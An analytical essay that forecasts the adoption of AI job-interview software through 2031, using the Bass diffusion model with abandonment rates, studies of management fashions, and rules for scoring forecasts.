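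Surveys of job seekers are even easier to misread. Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) reports that the share who have faced one rose by 13 percentage points in six months. But if each job seeker has had ten first interviews, about 63% will have met an AI interviewer even if software conducts only 9.5% of those interviews (1 − 0.905¹⁰ = 0.63).

A reasonable starting estimate for the end of 2026 is 15%, but anything from 8% to 35% is plausible.

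### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a simple model of how new products spread. If F is the share of firms that use a tool, then

dF/dt = (a + bF)(1 − F).

The left side is how fast the share of firms using the tool grows per year, and 1 − F is the share that don't use it yet. *a* is the influence of outside sources such as advertising and consultants, and *b* is the influence of earlier adopters. If *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.38, firms without the tool adopt it at a rate of 3% a year when no firm has it. Once half of all firms have it, the rate is 22% (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5). Since that rate applies only to the remaining half, another 11% of all firms adopt it per year.

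Starting from zero, the share after *t* years is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(a+b)t)) / (1 + (b/a) e^(−(a+b)t)).

This gives about 33% after five years and 81% after ten. If *b* is half as large, the figures are about 21% and 52%. These values of *a* and *b* are illustrative, and early data would barely help to estimate them. After three years, adoption is 15% in the first case and 11% in the second, a difference that many surveys couldn't detect. A forecaster therefore has to choose a value for *b* and wait years for enough data to check it.

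Two polls imply faster growth than the model predicts. With the larger *b*, the model's share never grows faster than about 11 points a year. The poll that HR Tech Feed describes implies that 19% of companies used AI for interviews in August 2025 (34% of 57%), and Greenhouse's figure fifteen months later was 52%. That rise of 33 points is more than twice the model's maximum for that period. Either AI interviews are spreading much faster than the model predicts with these illustrative values, or the two polls measured different things. The polls did differ in their questions, countries and respondents, but the forecaster can't rule out faster growth.

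If 15% of firms use the tool at the end of 2026, the model predicts 65% at the end of 2031 with the larger *b* and 45% with the smaller one. Both forecasts are probably too high, because the equation assumes that every firm eventually adopts the tool and none stops using it.

### What goes into *b*

The parameter *b* includes everything that makes adoption speed up as the number of users grows, so it doesn't measure imitation alone. Besides imitating each other, firms may learn from earlier users' results or need to keep up with competitors. The experiments in which firms learned about their competitors' adoption didn't separate these motives, and their estimates can't be used as values of *b*.

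The value of *b* can also reflect causes that have nothing to do with other firms. Applicants now use AI to send far more applications, and Greenhouse found that 97% of applications never lead to a conversation. As applications increase, every employer has more reason to buy an AI interviewer, whether or not its competitors have one. A falling price would have a similar effect. Suppose firms differ in what they would pay for the tool, with most near the middle and few at the extremes, and its price falls steadily. Few firms buy at first, then many, then the last few, which produces the same S-shaped curve even if no firm knows what any other is doing.

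A good fit between the Bass model and past adoption therefore doesn't prove that firms imitated each other or show what would stop them. If *b* mostly reflects learning, disappointing results should slow adoption, but if it mostly reflects the flood of applications, adoption should slow when applications do. Some employers have already responded to the flood in another way. In Greenhouse's poll, 57% of recruiters had added another interview with a person.

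### Adding abandonment

If users drop the tool at a rate of *c* a year and can take it up again later, the equation becomes

dF/dt = (a + bF)(1 − F) − cF.

Use stops growing when as many firms drop the tool as adopt it. With *c* at 15%, that happens when about 65% of firms use the tool for the larger *b*, and about 42% for the smaller *b*. At 65%, the adoption figure would stay steady even though nearly a tenth of all firms adopted the tool each year and as many dropped it.

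| Users who drop the tool each year | Long-run use, b = 0.38 | Long-run use, b = 0.19 | Use at end of 2031, b = 0.38 | Use at end of 2031, b = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 65% | 45% |
| 15% | 65% | 42% | 42% | 27% |
| 22% | 50% | 27% | 34% | 21% |
| 30% | 35% | 17% | 27% | 16% |

The last two columns assume that 15% of firms use the tool at the end of 2026. The forecast of 42% falls to 34% if the true figure is 8%, and rises to 55% if it is 35%.

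The 15% abandonment rate is an assumption, and so is treating a firm that has dropped the tool as no less likely to adopt it than one that has never tried it. If firms never return, use starting from zero with the larger *b* reaches 21% after five years, almost the same as the 22% it reaches when they can return. But it then peaks at about 35% after ten or eleven years and falls below 20% after twenty. Adoption figures for the first five years would therefore do little to distinguish a lasting practice from a management fad. However, firms that drop an AI interviewer have a good reason to try again, because vendors keep replacing the underlying models.

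### How earlier fashions declined

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many established companies wanted someone from an internet company on their board. Yue (2012), in *Asymmetric Effects of Fashions on the Formation and Dissolution of Networks*, studied ties between the two kinds of company from 1996 to 2006 among members of the S&P 1500, an index of large, midsize and small American firms. Yue counted a tie when an established company and an internet company shared a director or executive.

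Companies formed more of these ties when the press wrote favourably about internet companies and when more other companies in their industry or city had them. When the share of industry peers with ties was 10 percentage points higher, companies that had no tie the year before formed about 88% more new ones, while companies that already had a tie formed only about 20% more. Yue's explanation is that companies with a tie knew internet businesses first-hand and didn't need to rely on others' opinions.

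None of the three measures of fashion predicted when ties ended. When the industry-peer share was 10 points higher, the estimated change in the yearly risk of a tie ending was between a 13% fall and a 7% rise, so a large effect of industry peers is unlikely. About 22% of ties ended each year (503 endings in 2,259 years of observation), and companies restored only 12 broken ties within three years.

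The 22% is a comparison rather than an estimate for AI interviewers, because board seats differ from software subscriptions and directors leave for reasons such as retirement. The difference between forming and ending ties is more useful, as it suggests that when a fashion passes, fewer firms join but existing users don't rush to leave. In the model, *b* would fall while *c* stayed the same. If 42% of firms use AI interviews when *b* drops to zero, use falls slowly towards 17% and is still about 27% five years later.

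Demand for other management fashions also outlasted their popularity as topics. Jung and Lee (2016), in *Crossing the management fashion border*, describe how business media lost interest in total quality management after 1992, although demand for it hadn't disappeared by the mid-2000s. Its rival, business process re-engineering, meant redesigning a firm's work around information technology, often with large layoffs. It became popular after two articles in 1990 and faded as a topic in the mid to late 1990s, but consultants seem to have kept selling plenty of it for years.

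Jung and Lee studied American consulting firms that sold total quality management and were deciding whether to offer re-engineering too. Other firms' influence on that decision weakened as the boom turned to bust, while a firm's own capabilities became more important. Tolbert and Zucker found the opposite for civil service rules, where needs mattered early and conformity mattered later. Jung and Lee's study covers firms that sold the practice, not those that used it, but it is another reason to doubt that *b* stays constant for ten years.

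Some practices do collapse. The New Mexico growers gave up hybrid corn within two years because they all disliked the taste, and Yue cites research in which radio stations looked at what other stations were doing before dropping a strategy. The use of AI interviewers could collapse in the same way if many firms had the same bad experience at once, for instance if a court ruled against a product that thousands of them used. A gradual decline is more likely, but the forecast should assign some probability to a sudden one.

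### Practices change as they spread

By 2031, firms may use AI interviewers very differently than in 2026. In *Made to Fit*, Ansari, Fiss and Zajac describe such changes along two dimensions. Fidelity is how closely a firm's version resembles earlier versions of the practice, and extensiveness is how far the firm carries it out. If a retailer uses a vendor's standard interview for all its vacancies, its version is high in both. If it uses that interview only for warehouse jobs, it has what they call a low-dosage version. If it writes its own questions and scoring rules and uses them for all vacancies, its version is tailored. A distant version is low in both, such as an optional practice interview that doesn't affect who gets the job.

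The forecaster's definition of deep use measures only extensiveness, and does so imperfectly. A retailer with 900 warehouse vacancies and 100 office vacancies would count as a deep user even if it used the tool only in the warehouse. A version that differs greatly from the original wouldn't count as use at all if it isn't really the first interview. Ansari and colleagues note that a practice can change so much that it is more useful to call it a different one, so the forecaster has to decide in advance how much change makes it a different practice.

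Firms adapt a practice mainly because it doesn't fit them. The misfit may be technical, as when an AI interviewer doesn't connect to a firm's applicant database. The tool may also clash with the culture of a firm that prides itself on personal attention, or with the interests of recruiters who fear for their jobs. The firm can then change the tool, limit it or drop it. A firm that limits its AI interviewer to one kind of job still counts as a user, so adaptation keeps the abandonment rate down but makes use shallower.

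When a practice fits badly for technical reasons, Ansari and colleagues expect early adopters to use cautious versions close to the original, because they know little about it. They expect later adopters, who know more, to change it more and use it more widely. Just-in-time production, for example, began as a strict way to control the pace of a factory and grew into a broad approach to eliminating waste. The study of total quality management in American hospitals found the opposite pattern, with early adopters tailoring the practice and later ones taking the standard version. Forecasters can't yet know which pattern AI interviewers will follow. If they follow the first, the share of adopters who use them deeply should rise over time.

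Whether early or late adopters have more trouble with a tool also helps to separate learning from conformity. If firms learn from each other, early adopters should have the most trouble because they had the least information, but if firms adopt to conform, it should be late adopters, who took up the tool whether or not it suited them. Abandonment rates by year of adoption would therefore be much more informative than one overall rate.

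O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz (1998), in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations*, propose counting inefficient adoptions as well as total adoptions. They would measure how broadly a strategy spreads, how soon inefficient adoptions outnumber efficient ones, and by how much and for how long. They expect inefficient adoptions to come later, when a strategy reaches organisations unlike those where it first worked.

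Suppose an AI interviewer is worthwhile for 30 firms out of 100, and 45 use it. If the 30 suitable firms adopted first, only 15 users are wasting their money. If adoption had nothing to do with suitability, about 31 are. Well-suited and poorly suited firms would also abandon it at different rates. Suppose half of a group of users are well suited and leave at 5% a year, while the rest leave at 25%. The average rate starts at 15% and falls below 12% after three years, because most of the remaining firms are well suited. A forecast based only on the abandonment rate among new users would therefore be too high for later years.

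### Scoring the four conditions

Using the larger *b* instead of the smaller one changes the 2031 figure by 15 points. The four conditions that McKinley and colleagues named for downsizing can help with this choice, because they indicate where social pressure should be strongest. The table scores each condition from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong).

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on others for resources | 1 | Firms rely on hiring software from vendors that promote AI interviews, but also on applicants, some of whom refuse them |
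| Ambiguous performance standards | 2 | Managers disagree about what a good hire is, and 56% of SHRM's respondents don't formally measure whether their AI investments succeed |
| Uncertain core technologies | 1 | A large trial supports AI interviews for call centres, but little is known about other jobs |
| Frequent interaction between firms | 2 | Recruiters change employers, go to the same conferences and buy from the same vendors |

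The total is 6 out of 8. A simple rule gives the larger *b* a weight of 6/8 and the smaller one the remaining 2/8. With 15% abandonment, this gives 38% for the end of 2031 (0.75 × 42% + 0.25 × 27%). The rule is a judgement, defensible only as a consistent way of comparing tools, because McKinley and colleagues never tested the conditions or measured their relative strength. The conditions also strengthen whatever opinion prevails, so if recruiters come to regard AI interviews as a mistake, the same conferences will spread that view.

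A shift-planning tool would score lower on ambiguous standards, because a retailer can count absences and overtime. Firms can also lower their own score by running trials. McKinley and colleagues advised managers to try a reorganisation in one or two units and leave similar units unchanged for comparison. A firm that tested an AI interviewer this way would have less need to look at what other firms were doing.

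### Allowing for new evidence

Strong evidence on AI interviews could arrive before 2031. Suppose the forecaster sees a 25% chance of convincing trials in favour of them for most kinds of jobs, a 15% chance of convincing trials against them, and a 60% chance of nothing decisive. Suppose also that favourable trials raise both *a* and *b* by half, while unfavourable trials halve them. The forecast is then 56% with favourable trials, 20% with unfavourable trials and 38% otherwise, for a weighted average of 40%.

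Allowing for new evidence hardly changes the average, but it widens the range considerably. The calculation exaggerates the effect because it treats the evidence as if it arrived immediately. A study like that of Avery and colleagues takes about two years, so one that begins in 2028 would influence only the last year or two of the forecast. Firms also took up AI tools readily when the evidence was weak, which suggests they may respond less to evidence than is assumed here.

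### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters also have to correct for their own tendency to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September of that year.

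He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The Bass model makes the second mistake less likely, because once earlier adopters become the main influence, growth is roughly proportional to the number of users until the market starts to fill up. The model doesn't prevent the first mistake, and anyone who chose *b* from older kinds of hiring software would repeat it.

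Most of these forecasts concerned what AI can do or what AI companies earn, and firms can be slow to use a capable tool. The closest comparison is the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. If the use of AI interviews exceeds its forecast by the same proportion, it will be 57% instead of 40%. But Todd also found that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP and employment so far, so the economy has changed much less than AI has. The forecasts also weren't independent, since one unexpected acceleration could make dozens of them too low at once.

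Making about a third of the full correction seems sensible, which gives a final adoption estimate of 45%. An 80% range of 20% to 70% covers most of the scenarios above. Yu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the S&P 500 firms that had at least begun to explore AI used it in production in 2025, which is a rough guide to deep use. If 40% of the firms with AI interviewers use them for most first interviews by 2031, deep use will be 18% of all firms, with a range of perhaps 5% to 40%. The estimate for yearly abandonment stays at 15%, with a range of 7% to 30%.

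### Signs to watch

| Sign | Latest figure | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers introducing AI interviews, in Greenhouse's poll | 52%, and 73% with plans for the next year | Above 65% in late 2027 | Below 55% in late 2027 |
| Job seekers who have left a hiring process over an AI interview | 38% | The share falls as more people meet AI interviewers | It rises, especially among well-qualified applicants |
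| Yearly renewals by firms that use AI interviewers | No reliable figure | Above 90% | Below 75% |
| Independent trials outside call centres | Few, with little data on job performance | New staff perform better | No improvement, or clear bias |
| Applications per vacancy | Rising | The flood continues | Employers find a cheaper way to limit applications |

Firms' plans are weak evidence of what they will do, as McKinsey's surveys on job cuts showed. If half of the employers with plans in Greenhouse's poll follow through, the figure for late 2027 should be about 62%.

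The 38% counts anyone who has ever left a hiring process because of an AI interview. In the Philippine trial, only about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. An employer's loss per vacancy is probably closer to 5%, though applicants with better alternatives may be more likely to leave than people applying to call centres.

A single sign should usually change the forecast only a little. Suppose Greenhouse's figure stays below 55% in 2027, and the forecaster thinks this is twice as likely with the smaller *b* as with the larger one. The odds on the larger *b* fall from 3:1 to 1.5:1, so its weight falls from 75% to 60%. The forecast before the other adjustments then falls from 38% to 36%. A renewal rate of 70% would matter far more, because it would put abandonment at 30% and cut the same forecast to about 24%.

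### Checking the result

Settling the forecast would require asking a random sample of firms the exact question. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error would be about three points. Measuring abandonment requires asking the same firms two years in a row. If use rises from 40% to 45%, perhaps 5% of firms adopted the tool and none dropped it, or 11% adopted it and 6% dropped it. A forecaster who can't arrange such a survey could instead predict what an existing poll will report, though that poll may be a poor measure of what firms do.

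The score for a range should reward precision but penalize overconfidence. One standard score for an 80% range adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The range of 20% to 70% scores 50 if the result falls inside it. A forecaster who gave 40% to 50% would score 10 if the result were 45%, but 110 if it were 60% and 260 if it were 75%.

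Yes-or-no questions are easier to score. The estimate and range above imply about a 40% chance that more than half of firms will be using AI interviews at the end of 2031. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 40% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 either way.

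The forecast should also be more accurate than simple alternatives. If 38% of firms use the tool in 2031, the estimate of 45% is off by 7 points, the assumption that nothing changes is off by 23, and the plain Bass model with the larger *b* is off by 27. But one good result could be luck. A forecaster who made similar predictions every year for résumé ranking, staff ratings and shift planning would have a dozen results after three years, and could start to see whether the errors all went in the same direction.
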